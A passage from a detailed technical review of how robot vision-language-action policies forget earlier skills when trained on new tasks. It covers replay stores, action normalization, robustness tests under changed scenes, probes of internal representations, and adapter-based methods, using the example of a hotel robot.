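|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halogen lamp shining across the bin | 32 | 23 | 16 | 52 | 44 | 58 | 63 |
| Transparent bottles as objects | 49 | 46 | 43 | 65 | 65 | 58 | 66 |
| Checkerboard on the bottom of the bin | 50 | 67 | 48 | 71 | 47 | 89 | 90 |
| Gripper 1 cm longer and much narrower | 75 | 93 | 67 | 80 | 51 | 90 | 69 |
| Gripper moved 10 cm sideways | 43 | 73 | 50 | 60 | 56 | 91 | 98 |
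| No change, for comparison | 86 | 98 | 81 | 84 | 78 | 93 | 89 |

With 800 grasps, about 0.13% of the original data, the policy improved under four of the five changes. A network trained on the same mixture without pretraining succeeded in at most 37% of attempts under any change, and in none under two of them.

The improvement was erratic, however. With the longer gripper, success was 93% after 25 grasps but 69% after 800, which is below the 75% the policy managed before adaptation. Testing noise explains some of this, since a policy with a true success rate of 86% would often score anywhere from 76% to 96% in 50 attempts, but it can't explain a fall from 93% to 51%. Julian and colleagues blame the fixed number of training steps. In one run with the sideways gripper, performance rose until around 500,000 steps, then dropped below that of the original policy and never recovered, because the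 network had overfitted to its few new grasps. The recorded data doesn't show when to stop training, so someone has to test the policy on the robot.

### The chained experiment

Julian and colleagues also ran the five adaptations in sequence, each starting from the policy the previous one produced. Each update used 800 new grasps.

| Update | Change | Success in the chain | Single update, 800 grasps | Single update, best result |
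|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Halogen lamp | 63 | 63 | 63 |
| 2 | Transparent bottles | 74 | 66 | 66 |
| 3 | Checkerboard | 86 | 90 | 90 |
| 4 | Longer gripper | 88 | 69 | 93 |
| 5 | Gripper moved sideways | 91 | 98 | 98 |

They compare the chain with the last column, which gives the best of the six single-step results for each change. The differences range from −7 to +8 points, which they consider within their margin of error. This comparison disadvantages the chain, which had only one try per change. Over the last four changes, the chain scores an average of 4 points higher than single updates with the same number of grasps. Four rounds of earlier training had evidently not reduced the policy's ability to adapt.

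Julian and colleagues tested each version of the policy only on the change it had just been trained for, so their results don't show whether the policy could still handle earlier changes, such as the halogen lamp or the transparent bottles, after the fifth update. In the version of the paper published at a robotics conference, they state that the repeatedly updated policies did not forget the original grasping task. However, the only measurements they show for this come from a simulation with a single update, from opaque to transparent objects. They leave backward transfer to future work.

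The policy may well have retained the original task, because half the data in every update was original grasping data. The intermediate conditions lacked this protection. According to the experiment's flow chart, training for the bottles used no lamp data, and training for the checkerboard used no bottle data. The experiment is good evidence that a policy can keep learning through five successive updates, but it provides almost no evidence about which earlier abilities the policy retains.

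The new grasps also came from the single-step experiments, where the original policy had made them. In a real series of adaptations, each version would gather its own data, and a version that had become worse at grasping would gather fewer successful grasps for the next version to learn from.

### Ten tasks on one and two arms

Zhu and colleagues did retest old tasks. Their 4,000 demonstrations cover five one-armed tasks (stacking bowls, hanging a cup, pressing a button, folding a towel and pushing a box) and five two-armed tasks (cooking bread, placing a cola, placing fruit, folding a T-shirt and packing a bag). They fine-tuned all 2.7 billion parameters of the VLA π0.5 on each set in sequence, without low-rank adaptation.

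After sequential fine-tuning, the policy averaged 31.4 points out of 100 on the one-armed tasks and 38.3 on the two-armed ones. These averages include the task it had just learned, so they overstate how well it retained the earlier ones. Together, the 31.4 average and the backward transfer of −81.0 on the one-armed tasks imply that the first four tasks averaged at least 95 points when the policy learned them and between 14 and 19 at the end. With replay, the policy's final average was 97.2 on both sets.

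The replay procedure is simple. Training on the first task takes 4,000 steps, each on a batch of 128 examples. The program then picks a fifth of that task's recordings at random and stores them whole. Every later task takes 5,000 steps, about 1,000 on stored recordings and 4,000 on new ones. After task $k$, the program sets a quota for every task so far,

$$n = \max\left(1,\ \left\lfloor \frac{0.2\,N}{k} \right\rfloor\right),$$

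where $N$ is the number of recordings that the task started with. It discards the surplus from the older tasks at random and adds $n$ recordings of the new one.

| Tasks learned | Share kept per task | Of 500 one-armed recordings | Of 300 two-armed recordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 100 | 60 |
| 2 | 10% | 50 | 30 |
| 5 | 4% | 20 | 12 |
| 10 | 2% | 10 | 6 |

As old tasks accumulate, each gets fewer replay steps as well as fewer stored recordings. During the second update, all of the roughly 1,000 replay steps go to one old task. During the tenth, nine old tasks share them, which leaves about 110 steps each. The two scores of 97.2 come from sequences of five tasks, in which the policy always trained with at least 25 recordings of each old one-armed task and 15 of each old two-armed one. The scores are therefore weak evidence of how a policy would perform with 10 or 6. Zhu and colleagues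 also set up a sequence of all ten tasks, alternating between one arm and two, in which the quota falls to 2%.

### How little old data is enough

The first version of the study, dated May 2026, covered only the first four one-armed tasks but varied the replay settings. All scores below were measured after the last update.

| Training | Bowls | Cup | Button | Towel | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
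| Each task alone | 100 | 97.5 | 100 | 52 | 87.4 |
| All tasks jointly | 95 | 85 | 13.3 | 88 | 70.3 |
| Sequential, no replay | 15 | 25 | 13.3 | 96 | 37.3 |
| Replay, store of 100 recordings | 96.3 | 97.5 | 90 | 90 | 93.5 |
| Replay, store of 10 recordings | 96.3 | 80 | 86.7 | 82 | 86.3 |
| Replay, one recording per task | 90 | 60 | 100 | 92 | 85.5 |
| Replay, store of 100, half of all steps | 100 | 80 | 80 | 92 | 88.0 |

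Without replay, the final policy completed an average of fewer than one of the four steps in stacking a bowl, so in most attempts it did not even grasp the bowl. Zhu and colleagues observed that it confused objects of the same colour, such as the green button and the green bowl, and that grasping movements for one object replaced those for another.

A single recording per old task kept the average at 85.5, with an NBT of only 1.9 points. This is surprising because in the simulations in *Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning*, a store of the same relative size, 0.2%, left both large policies with severe losses. One likely reason is that the two stores held very different amounts of data. The simulated store held ten separate moments per task, while a complete recording, from cameras that take 30 images a second, probably holds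 hundreds, spanning the whole task.

Hanging the cup seems to need more than that. The task's score fell from 97.5 to 80 and then to 60 as the store shrank, and Zhu and colleagues suggest that tasks that require precise positioning need more varied recordings. But the task scored 57.5 in a run that had the full store and replayed it in a tenth of the steps, compared with 75 in a run that replayed it in a twentieth. More replay should not have made the policy worse, so much of this variation is probably chance.

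When replay took up half of the steps, the policy learned the button task poorly, scoring 33.3 right after training on it. The score later rose to 80 as replay continued. This late improvement is the only reason the run has the best NBT in the study, −13.6.

### Was joint training given a fair chance?

Replay beat joint training in both versions of the study, although joint training is supposed to be the upper bound. In the ten-task version, both had 24,000 steps for five tasks (4,000 + 4 × 5,000 for replay). Zhu and colleagues weighted the joint data so that each task got about 4,800 steps. Under replay, the first two tasks got more than that, around 6,100 and 5,100 steps by the end, and the other three got less, between 4,000 and 4,600. Joint training, however, had all of the recordings throughout.

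Giving both methods equal computation is only one way to make the comparison fair. Zhu and colleagues report a single length of joint training, with the settings they used for everything else, and a mixture of five tasks may need a longer run or a different learning rate. In the four-task version, the button task accounts for 19 of the 23 points between replay and joint training. The policy mastered that task when trained on it alone, so the task is not difficult. Zhu and colleagues propose that the tasks' updates interfered, that tasks with richer images crowded out the button, and that the tasks' losses differed in size, but they did not test these explanations separately. Sampling may also explain the gap. By default, the π0.5 software draws more often from larger datasets, and recordings of button presses are probably short. If the four-task version used that default, the policy saw less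 of the button than of any other task.

The practical finding for a robot's owner still holds despite these doubts. A policy that learned its tasks one after another, with a small store of earlier data, performed at least as well as one trained on all the tasks together for the same number of steps. Showing that sequential learning is *better* would require comparing it with a well-tuned joint training run.

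### Attempts, seeds and partial credit

Zhu and colleagues do not give the number of attempts behind each score. Every score in the four-task table is consistent with ten attempts, the number the same team reports for its follow-up study. With ten attempts, one complete failure lowers a score by 10 points. The main result, a difference between 15 and 96, is too large to be due to chance. But the difference between 86.3 and 85.5 is too small to justify choosing between a store of 10 recordings and one recording per task.

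All training runs used the same random seed, 42. Another seed would change which recordings the program stores and the order in which the policy trains on them. With only one recording stored per task, the choice could matter a great deal, because that recording might be a clumsy demonstration.

Because of partial credit, an average of 97.2 on four-step tasks could mean a failure rate anywhere from about 3% to 11%. If the hotel's robot hung 200 cups a day, it would fail between about 6 and 22 times a day. The four-task table also contains at least one mistake. It lists a forward transfer of −50 for sequential fine-tuning, which is impossible given the scores and the NBT in the same row.

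All the experiments used one type of robot in one laboratory, with the same cameras in the same positions for training and testing. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge the limits of using a single platform. For example, a hotel's second robot might have a slightly different camera angle, and the old recordings would have to remain valid for that angle too.

### The scale of the movements

Before training, Zhu and colleagues' software rescales each component $a$ of the recorded movements, such as the change in one joint's angle, to

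$$\tilde a = 2\,\frac{a - q_{0.01}}{q_{0.99} - q_{0.01}} - 1,$$

where $q_{0.01}$ and $q_{0.99}$ are the values below which 1% and 99% of the recorded movements lie. Most values then fall between −1 and 1.

Their good results came from keeping the first task's limits throughout. If each task has its own limits, closing the gripper in the same way has one value in a batch of old data and another in a batch of new data. Replay then becomes counterproductive, because the two kinds of batch alternately push the same weights in different directions.

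A fixed scale solves that problem but depends on which task comes first. In *FAN*, a September follow-up from largely the same team, Hong, Zhu and colleagues (2026) ran the one-armed and two-armed tasks in two orders each. The first orders began with stacking bowls and cooking bread, and the second with pressing the button and placing the cola. All runs used replay with the usual settings. The table gives final average scores.

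| Where the limits came from | One arm, first order | One arm, second order | Two arms, first order | Two arms, second order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each task's own data | 74.2 | 78.5 | 53.0 | 42.3 |
| The first task, throughout | 97.2 | 45.7 | 97.2 | 68.0 |
| Own data in training, first task in tests | 51.3 | 22.0 | 17.3 | 13.0 |
| New and stored data, recomputed at every update | 73.7 | 73.0 | 56.8 | 32.5 |
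| Separate calibration recordings (FAN) | 98.4 | 94.4 | 95.7 | 92.7 |

The two scores of 97.2 match the replay results of Zhu and colleagues. With the same method and tasks in another order, the scores fall to 45.7 and 68.0. The policy failed to learn the later tasks rather than forgetting the earlier ones, since backward transfer stayed at 0.1 and −2.1. Pressing a button takes small movements, so the limits used to scale them are narrow. If a joint turns by at most 0.1° per step for the button and 1.2° for folding a towel, the towel movement becomes 12 on the button's scale, far outside the range the network has learned. Hong and colleagues found that movements were stretched up to 12 times in the one-armed sequence and almost 35 times in the two-armed one.

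Their remedy, foresight action normalization (FAN), sets the limits from recordings made before any task training. Someone first lists the kinds of movement the robot is likely to need, such as reaching, pushing and rotating, at various heights and in various directions. An operator then steers the robot through these movements in eight recordings, without any of the objects from the actual tasks. The limits stay fixed throughout the lineage. Changing the task order altered individual tasks' scores by 4.2 points on average with FAN, compared with 17.5 to 48.5 for the other methods.

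Very wide limits would not solve the problem. When Hong and colleagues widened FAN's range by a factor of 2.5, final scores in the second orders fell by about 24 points. With a wider range, the same error in the network's output becomes a larger error at the joint. An output that is off by 0.05 moves a joint 0.05° too far if the range is ±1°, and 0.125° too far if it is ±2.5°.

FAN matters most because it changes how to read the earlier result. Replay nearly eliminated forgetting in both orders, but the earlier finding that the policy also learned every task well depended on a fortunate first task. In the original orders, FAN brought no clear gain, with differences of 1.2 and −1.5 points. The follow-up shares the first study's weaknesses, including ten attempts per score and a single laboratory, and some of their results conflict. In the four-task version, a policy trained with each task's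 own limits did better when tested with the first task's limits, but in the follow-up the same switch made performance much worse in all four sequences. FAN also requires someone to anticipate the movements that later tasks will need. If the hotel later asked its robot to wipe tables with long sweeping movements that nobody had listed, the owner would again have to choose between keeping a scale that doesn't fit and changing it, which would disturb every earlier skill.

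### Why two arms are harder

Zhu and colleagues found two-armed skills more fragile than one-armed skills, although the two-armed tasks ended with slightly higher averages under sequential fine-tuning. The difference was clearer in the follow-up, where the one-armed sequences ended at about 76 points on average and the two-armed ones at about 48 with each task's own limits. When the limits changed at every update, backward transfer was −13.1 and −21.2 with one arm, and −20.2 and −36.4 with two.

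Part of the reason is that the policy outputs seven numbers per arm, and in a coordinated movement both sets must be right at the same moment. If an update left each arm with a 90% chance of doing its part, and the errors were independent, both arms would succeed together in 81% of attempts. One-armed training may also do direct damage. In one-armed tasks, Hong and colleagues hold all seven numbers for the left arm at zero. If the training data contain those zeros, every one-armed update also trains the policy to keep the left arm still, in front of the same cameras and often at the same table.

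Standard replay gives the fragile two-armed skills less protection because it stores the same percentage of every task's recordings. The two-armed tasks have fewer recordings, so they end up with 6 in the store after ten tasks, while the one-armed tasks have 10. Asymmetric replay would give the two-armed tasks a larger share of the store or of the replay steps, but it would require either less practice on the one-armed tasks or a longer training run. With FAN's scaling and ordinary replay, the two-armed sequences finished only about 2 points behind the one-armed ones, so an owner should probably fix the scale before adjusting the shares.

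### Results from other laboratories

Two further hardware studies use world action models, which predict upcoming camera images and the robot's movements. In *Data-Free Continual Learning for World Action Model with Rectified Generative Replay*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2026) taught an arm with a 20-joint hand to make five kinds of sandwich, using 50 demonstrations for each. In every task the robot puts a filling on bread and covers it with a second slice, and only the filling differs, such as steak or fried egg. Sequential fine-tuning still caused catastrophic forgetting, so the wide variety of Zhu and colleagues' tasks cannot be the only reason for the losses they saw on hardware.

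Replay again prevented most of the loss, even without stored recordings. After each task, Fang and colleagues' model generates artificial recordings from the task's instruction alone. Other software cuts off aimless movement after the sandwich is finished and discards recordings whose images and movements do not match. Replaying the remaining recordings removed more than 90% of the forgetting, as measured by partial credit, and worked almost as well as replaying real ones.

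*World Action Models Enable Continual Imitation Learning with Recurrent Generative Replays* reports a much weaker effect on three tasks with a different arm. NBT was 96.3 with sequential fine-tuning and 60.5 with generated recordings. The quality of the recordings may account for much of the gap between the two studies. In Fang and colleagues' simulated tests, NBT averaged 16.5 points when the model replayed everything it had generated, 2.3 after the cutting and filtering, and 0.1 with real demonstrations.

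## Tests under changed conditions and inside the network

A policy can keep its score on every old task and still perform worse when something in the room changes. Most of the tests described so far would miss this because they repeat the training conditions, with the same cameras, lamps and starting pose. Ruiz and colleagues retested old tasks under new conditions after every update, and found that performance had dropped sharply in a policy whose scores under the training conditions had hardly changed.

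### Seven kinds of change

Researchers trained Pi0 with the 20% replay store (1,000 moments per task) from *Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning*. After each of the ten tasks in a suite, they tested the policy on every task it had learned so far, using both the standard LIBERO scenes and those of *LIBERO-Plus*, which contains 10,030 altered versions of the LIBERO tasks.

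The table lists the success rate, in percent, under each alteration. One column is for a publicly released Pi0, and the other is for Ruiz and colleagues' Pi0 right after it learned each task, averaged over the four suites.

| Change | What differs from training | Released Pi0 | Sequentially trained Pi0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 94.2 | 74.5 |
| Lighting | Colour, direction, highlights, shadows | 79.6 | 68.5 |
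| Image noise | Blur and other distortions | 79.4 | 54.3 |
| Background | Texture of walls, floor or table | 78.5 | 47.5 |
| Layout | Extra objects, or the target in a new position | 70.4 | 45.3 |
| Wording | Longer or less direct instructions | 61.0 | 33.5 |
| Camera | Up to twice as far away, up to 75° around the scene, or turned by 2° to 10° | 15.8 | 42.8 |
| Starting pose | Joints shifted by 0.1 to 0.5 (apparently radians, so about 6° to 29°) | 6.6 | 23.8 |

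The two policies were trained differently, so their scores are hard to compare. But for both, a new starting pose hurt performance the most and new lighting hurt it the least.

Some of the changes are drastic, such as swinging the camera 75° around the table, which alters the view far more than a mount sagging by a few degrees. The altered tasks come in five levels of difficulty, and results for each level would be more informative to an owner than these averages.

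Memorised positions explain part of the weakness. Several models in the *LIBERO-Plus* tests ignored extra objects on the table but failed when the target was moved. OpenVLA-OFT did about as well on the grocery tasks without an instruction as with one. When the instruction named a different grocery, such as tomato sauce instead of alphabet soup, success fell almost to zero, and the robot tended to go for the original object. Two changes at once did more harm than their separate effects would predict, whereas Ruiz and colleagues report each kind of change separately.

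Newer policies are much less fragile. In the *LIBERO-Plus* experiments, further training on more than 20,000 recordings from varied scenes raised one model's overall score on the altered tasks from 67.9% to 79.5%. The world action model in *ΔWAM* (2026) scores 87.8% after training on the standard demonstrations alone, and 96.2% with altered starting poses. Ruiz and colleagues tested only Pi0, so it is unknown whether a less fragile policy would keep its advantage through ten updates.

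### Weak at first, weaker later

Some of the weakness is present as soon as the policy has learned a task. The table shows it separately from the loss that forgetting causes later.

| Suite | Success when learned: ordinary | Success when learned: changed | NBT: ordinary | NBT: changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 0.79 | 0.52 | 0.026 | 0.40 |
| Object | 0.91 | 0.64 | −0.005 | 0.48 |
| Goal | 0.72 | 0.47 | −0.017 | 0.42 |
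| LIBERO-10 | 0.56 | 0.18 | −0.036 | 0.16 |

On Spatial, success starts at 52% under changed conditions, compared with 79% under ordinary ones. Because this NBT counts the last task as zero, a value of 0.40 means that the nine earlier tasks lost about 44 points on average, which leaves them at roughly 8% success. Under ordinary conditions, the same policy drops only from 79% to about 76%, so an owner who tested it only there would miss the loss.

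On both LIBERO-10 and Goal, the policy lost practically all of its initial performance, often after only one or two further tasks. NBT was lower on LIBERO-10 because the policy started at only 18% there and so had less to lose.

These results come from a single random seed. Some scores come from as few as four test scenes, which may be why the policy did better on Spatial with altered lighting (86%) than without (79%). NBT also varied across the kinds of change, with standard deviations of 0.09 to 0.17. Still, the difference between about 0 and 0.4 on three suites is far too large for small samples to explain.

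On Spatial and Object, the policy could still do some old tasks at certain checkpoints, and these were largely the same tasks and checkpoints under each kind of change. The correlation between results under two kinds of change averaged 0.73 on Spatial and 0.82 on Object. It barely fell when Ruiz and colleagues allowed for ordinary success rates, so the pattern is not explained only by some tasks being easier. They suspect a common cause inside the network. A simpler possibility is that the policy repeats one familiar movement in an unfamiliar scene, perhaps from the newest task, and succeeds when an old task needs nearly the same movement. Videos of the failed attempts could test this.

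It is also unclear whether training on new tasks or rehearsing old ones causes the damage. The policy rehearses old tasks only on stored data, all recorded with the original camera position and lighting. Ruiz and colleagues suspect that this narrows the policy. *Robust Finetuning of Vision-Language-Action Robot Policies via Parameter Merging* (2025) offers some support, since ordinary fine-tuning on a single new task produced a policy that performed poorly on variations of that task. Further training on the stored data alone would separate the two causes.

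### Three measurements inside the network

To see what changes inside the policy, Ruiz and colleagues recorded the lists of numbers that the network computes at three points: after the vision part, which processes the images; after the multimodal part, which combines them with the instruction; and in the action part, which produces the movements. Each list is a representation of what the robot senses at one moment.

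Centered kernel alignment (CKA) compares how two checkpoints represent the same moments. If each row of $X$ holds one checkpoint's representation of a moment, and the same row of $Y$ holds the other's, then

$$\text{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\lVert Y_c^\top X_c \rVert_F^2}{\lVert X_c^\top X_c \rVert_F\ \lVert Y_c^\top Y_c \rVert_F}.$$

The subscript $c$ means that each column's average has been subtracted, and $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. CKA is 1 if moments that are close together for one checkpoint are equally close for the other, and falls towards 0 as the two arrangements diverge. Two policies would move the arm differently and soon see different images, so Ruiz and colleagues fed both checkpoints the same recorded attempts.

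The vision part drifted little, even though low-rank adaptation limited changes only in the other parts. Its CKA under changed conditions was within 0.02 of its value under ordinary ones. The multimodal representations drifted slightly but consistently more under changed conditions. The action part showed the largest gap between the two conditions but also the most variation, partly because its numbers come from the first of ten refinement steps and still contain much of the random starting noise.

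The size of these gaps is uncertain because the recordings of ordinary scenes came from the final checkpoint, while those of changed scenes came from the checkpoint that had just learned the task, since the final one rarely succeeded there. CKA can also miss damage. It stays at 1 if an update rotates all representations together, because this preserves the distances between them. But a later layer that takes an object's sideways position from the first number in each representation will get the wrong value if the rotation moves that information to the second.

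Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares representations across conditions instead of across checkpoints. It takes the average similarity among representations from ordinary scenes, adds the same average for changed scenes, and subtracts twice the average similarity between the two groups. A value near zero means the groups are indistinguishable. MMD was largest for much the same tasks and checkpoints under every kind of change, with average correlations between 0.67 and 0.77. This pattern also appeared on Goal and LIBERO-10, where success rates were too close to zero to reveal a pattern. It is consistent with a common cause, but Ruiz and colleagues did not alter the representations to see whether success would return.

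Linear probes show what information a simple later layer could extract from a representation. They predict a quantity, here the position of the gripper or the object it handles, as a weighted sum of the numbers in the representation. A probe's score, R², is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for predictions as accurate as always guessing the average, and negative for worse ones.

Probes generally did best when Ruiz and colleagues fitted and tested them in ordinary scenes. The same probes failed in changed scenes. The median R² for the object's position was −1.32 on the multimodal representations, a squared error 2.3 times that of guessing the average, and −3.33 on the action part's representations. New probes fitted in the changed scenes recovered part of the accuracy in most cases. The network therefore still seems to encode where things are, in a form that probes fitted in ordinary scenes can't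 decode.

This is weaker evidence about forgetting than it may appear. The reported figures pool all checkpoints, so they do not show that the mismatch grew as the policy learned more tasks. Ruiz and colleagues also fitted the probes without penalizing large weights, and such probes can be very inaccurate on unfamiliar inputs. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that the policy has ever used it.

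### Swapping parts and relearning

Huihan Liu and colleagues looked for the damage more directly by combining the vision-language part of one version of Pi0 with the action part of another. One version had just learned a task, and the other had since been trained on the next task. They stored only ten moments per task, so that the policy forgot heavily.

Both combinations did worse on the earlier task than the version that had just learned it, but better than the fully updated one. The newer vision-language part caused the larger drop on all four suites, most of all on LIBERO-10, where the scenes differ most. On Object, where every task needs similar movements, the newer action part lowered performance only slightly.

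A network that combines old and updated parts can fail because the parts no longer match, even if the updated part has lost nothing. Suppose one part of a network doubles a signal and the next halves it. An update that changes these factors to 4 and ¼ leaves the final output unchanged, but combining the new first part with the old second part gives twice the right value. In Liu and colleagues' results, the fully updated policy did worst, so there was also real forgetting. It is unknown how much of each drop in performance comes from mismatch.

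They also measured how quickly the policy could relearn the earlier task when it started with the vision-language part as it was after training on the next task. The table gives how many steps it needed to regain the original peak success rate, as a share of the original training steps.

| Suite | Pi0 | BC-Transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 6.6% | 136% |
| Object | 6.7% | 180% |
| Goal | 6.2% | 33% |
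| LIBERO-10 | 10.5% | 187% |

Pi0 needed at most about 1,050 steps to relearn a task, compared with 10,000 steps in the original training runs. BC-Transformer usually took longer to relearn a task than it had taken to learn it the first time. Liu and colleagues conclude that Pi0 had retained much of what it had learned about the task.

Pi0 may have relearned a task quickly partly because it had since trained on the next one, which used the same arm and often the same objects. That practice might have made any similar task easier to learn. A better comparison would be a version of Pi0 that had learned the next task but not the earlier one. The test also covered only one later task and used all of the original demonstrations, not just the ten stored moments.

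### Where the damage lies

The swaps point to the vision-language part as the source of the harm, whereas CKA shows the most drift in the action part. Both results can hold because the action part takes the vision-language part's output as input, so its representations can change even if its own weights do not. Swapping tests which part's new weights do the harm, while CKA measures only where representations change.

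The vision-language part that Liu and colleagues swapped as a unit includes both the vision part and the multimodal part in Ruiz and colleagues' study. The results would be consistent if most of the harm arose where the network combines images with instructions, but this reading is tentative because CKA may have missed a rotation in the vision part. The studies also examined different failures. Liu and colleagues' policy had almost no stored data and forgot under ordinary conditions, while Ruiz and colleagues' policy had a hundred times as much and failed only when the conditions changed.

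GR00T shows that where forgetting occurs depends on which parts of the network are trained. Its image and language parts were frozen, yet it forgot heavily without replay, so all of that forgetting arose in the part that produces movements. Freezing a policy's vision-language part therefore does not guarantee that the policy will keep its skills.

### Knowledge lost before the first update

A VLA may already have lost much of its general ability through training on robot data by the time its owner receives it. *Actions as Language* (Hancock, Wu and colleagues, 2025) tested OpenVLA and Prismatic, the image-and-text model it came from, on twelve sets of questions about images. OpenVLA scored zero on ten of them, including one that requires reading text in pictures, on which Prismatic scored 42.5. π0.5 also scored low on most of the tests, although its developers had mixed image-and-text data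 into its robot training.

A score of zero does not necessarily mean that a model has lost the knowledge being tested. Random guessing would earn some points on multiple-choice questions, so OpenVLA had probably stopped giving answers in a usable form. It scored 43.0 on the Chinese version of one test and zero on the English version, a gap that is hard to explain by lost knowledge alone.

Kachaev, Kolosov and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Blind Your VLA*, avoided this problem by having OpenVLA answer through movement. In simulation, it had to put a carrot on whichever board showed the named colour, sign or symbol. Compared with Prismatic, which was asked to point out the right board, OpenVLA did about as well with colours but much worse with traffic signs, arrows and weather symbols. They suggest that a model loses concepts missing from its robot data. Ruiz and colleagues found only small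 drift in Pi0's vision part, but they measured it from the point where the policy had learned each task, so the two results are compatible.

Hancock and colleagues reduced the loss by describing movements in ordinary words and numbers and training with low-rank adaptation. Their policy kept over 85% of the original model's performance on the image questions. A variant that wrote the digits of each movement as rarely used symbols did about as well on those questions but worse on the robot. When asked to pick up the item above a picture of the cartoon character Ash Ketchum, it succeeded in 30% of attempts, compared with 60% for the version that used ordinary numbers. A good score on image questions therefore does not reliably show that a robot can use the same knowledge when it acts.

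### What hidden knowledge is worth to a robot

Research on language models suggests that a network can fail at a task it learned earlier while still retaining the skill. In *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models* (2025), accuracy on an old task fell from nearly 100% to about 10% within 150 training steps, but further experiments recovered it.

Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, studied a similar collapse in a model trained on invented biographies. When they trained it on certain new facts, it lost many of the old ones, recovered some as training continued, and then slowly lost them for good. Early in this training, the representations of all facts shifted in the same direction, so the model could not recall many old facts even though their representations remained distinct from one another. Removing this shift prevented the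 collapse. The slower, lasting loss came from changes specific to each fact.

Pi0 might still have the skills it fails to show under changed conditions, given the shared pattern and the partial success of the new probes. Nobody has yet shown this by removing a shared shift from a robot policy and recovering the skill. Robot policies also differ from language models in that they can't always retry after a mistake, since a robot that misjudges the position of a glass may break it.

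For the hotel, hidden knowledge would be useful mainly after someone had noticed the problem, because it could make the problem quicker to fix. For example, the robot might start dropping bowls when staff replace the lamp above the sink after the third update. If the network still holds part of the old skill, a short round of retraining may be enough to restore it.

Even this repair is uncertain. Huihan Liu and colleagues measured fast relearning only under ordinary conditions, with all of the original demonstrations available. The hotel may have deleted its own, and recordings made under the old lamp might not help under the new one, so staff might have to record new demonstrations. The repair would also update the same policy again, which could make the robot worse at hanging cups.

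## Comparative trials of ways to protect earlier skills

*Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning* found that, in simulation, replaying about a fifth of the old data kept the scores of large policies almost intact. Other methods are useful mainly to an owner who has deleted the old recordings, can keep only a few, or wants to be sure that an update won't change an old skill. These methods give each task its own adapter, average old and new weights, generate substitutes for old recordings, or leave the weights unchanged. All of them did well in their inventors' trials, but several moved the risk of failure to another part of the system.

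### Separate adapters

Training separate adapters on a frozen policy protects old skills, but requires a way to select the right adapter for each task. *CLARE* (Römer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) automates both this selection and the decision of whether a new task needs a new adapter.

Their method, CLARE, relies on discriminators. Each one is a small network that compresses the signals in one layer of the policy and tries to rebuild them. Because a discriminator trains on a single task, it rebuilds that task's signals more accurately than those of other tasks. CLARE adds a task in five steps:

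1. Run the new demonstrations through the policy and measure how badly each existing discriminator rebuilds the signals in its layer.
2. Convert each error into a z-score, the number of standard deviations by which it exceeds that discriminator's usual error.
3. If every z-score in a layer exceeds a threshold γ, add a new adapter there. Otherwise, reuse the adapter whose discriminator has the smallest error.
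4. If no layer has gained an adapter, add one to the shallowest layer.
5. Train the new adapters on the new demonstrations with everything else frozen, then train one new discriminator for every layer.

While the robot runs, each layer uses the adapter whose discriminator best reconstructs the current signals and adds that adapter's output to its own.

Römer and colleagues tested CLARE on a policy with about 200 million parameters, pretrained on LIBERO-90. The table gives percentages, averaged over three seeds.

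| Method | Long: success when learned | Long: NBT | Goal: success when learned | Goal: NBT | Spatial: success when learned | Spatial: NBT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential fine-tuning | 76.1 | 74.7 | 94.1 | 95.3 | 94.7 | 94.6 |
| Sequential LoRA, merged | 73.1 | 71.6 | 90.1 | 90.8 | 90.1 | 89.2 |
| PackNet | 37.2 | 41.3 | 60.3 | 67.0 | 54.7 | 60.3 |
| Experience replay | 76.6 | 22.7 | 94.4 | 25.1 | 92.7 | 20.9 |
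| CLARE | 75.0 | 1.9 | 89.7 | 0.3 | 88.0 | 0.9 |

CLARE forgot almost nothing without using any old data, but it scored up to 5 points lower than replay on new tasks. Over a sequence of 40 tasks, its forgetting (NBT) was −1.0, compared with 23.2 for replay. Large VLAs forget far less under replay, so CLARE's lead might be much smaller with a large VLA, but Römer and colleagues did not test one.

A physical arm also learned five tasks, such as stacking bowls and putting a moka pot on a stove, with ten attempts per test. After the last task, average success was 64% with CLARE and 40% with replay. CLARE's success rate on the moka pot task was 20% when it learned the task, 50% after the next update and 30% after the one following, although the adapters for the task had not changed. Unless the robot was choosing different adapters, those swings and CLARE's NBT of −2.9 are due to chance.

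On LIBERO-Long, success averaged 75% over the whole sequence with adapters in the layer that prepares the observations, but only 42% with adapters in the layers that generate movements. Römer and colleagues acknowledge that their choice of layers assumes a base policy that can already produce a wide range of movements. A hotel robot that had never made a wiping movement might not learn one this way.

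### Choosing the wrong adapter

Preserving a skill does not help if the robot loads a different one. When the hotel adds an adapter for glasses, the adapter for cups stays the same, but the robot must now choose between the two. If a new lamp makes the signals from a cup resemble those from a glass, the robot may load the adapter for glasses to handle a cup.

Römer and colleagues describe a less obvious version of this failure. Suppose task 2 adds an adapter to a deep layer but reuses an old one in a shallow layer, and task 3 adds a new adapter to the shallow layer. When the robot returns to task 2, the shallow layer may use task 3's adapter, so the deep adapter receives inputs it was not trained on. To prevent this, CLARE trains a discriminator for every task in every layer, including layers where the task adds no adapter.

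In one test, the instruction changed while the arm was moving, from putting a block in a drawer to closing the drawer. The arm switched correctly in all ten attempts, although the two scenes looked almost the same. The hardware trial included ordinary changes in daylight and slight camera drift, but no deliberate changes like those that made Pi0 fail in Ruiz and colleagues' tests.

*LiMoDE* (Gu and Wang, 2026) adds one adapter, called an expert, for each new task. A router (a small network that scores the experts) blends the two with the highest scores. The old experts stay frozen, but the router keeps learning, so later training can change the blend for an old task. To limit this, *LiMoDE* stores the router's inputs and outputs for each old task and penalises later changes in its outputs for those inputs. These records take up 60.7 MB per task, compared with 1.4 GB for conventional replay.

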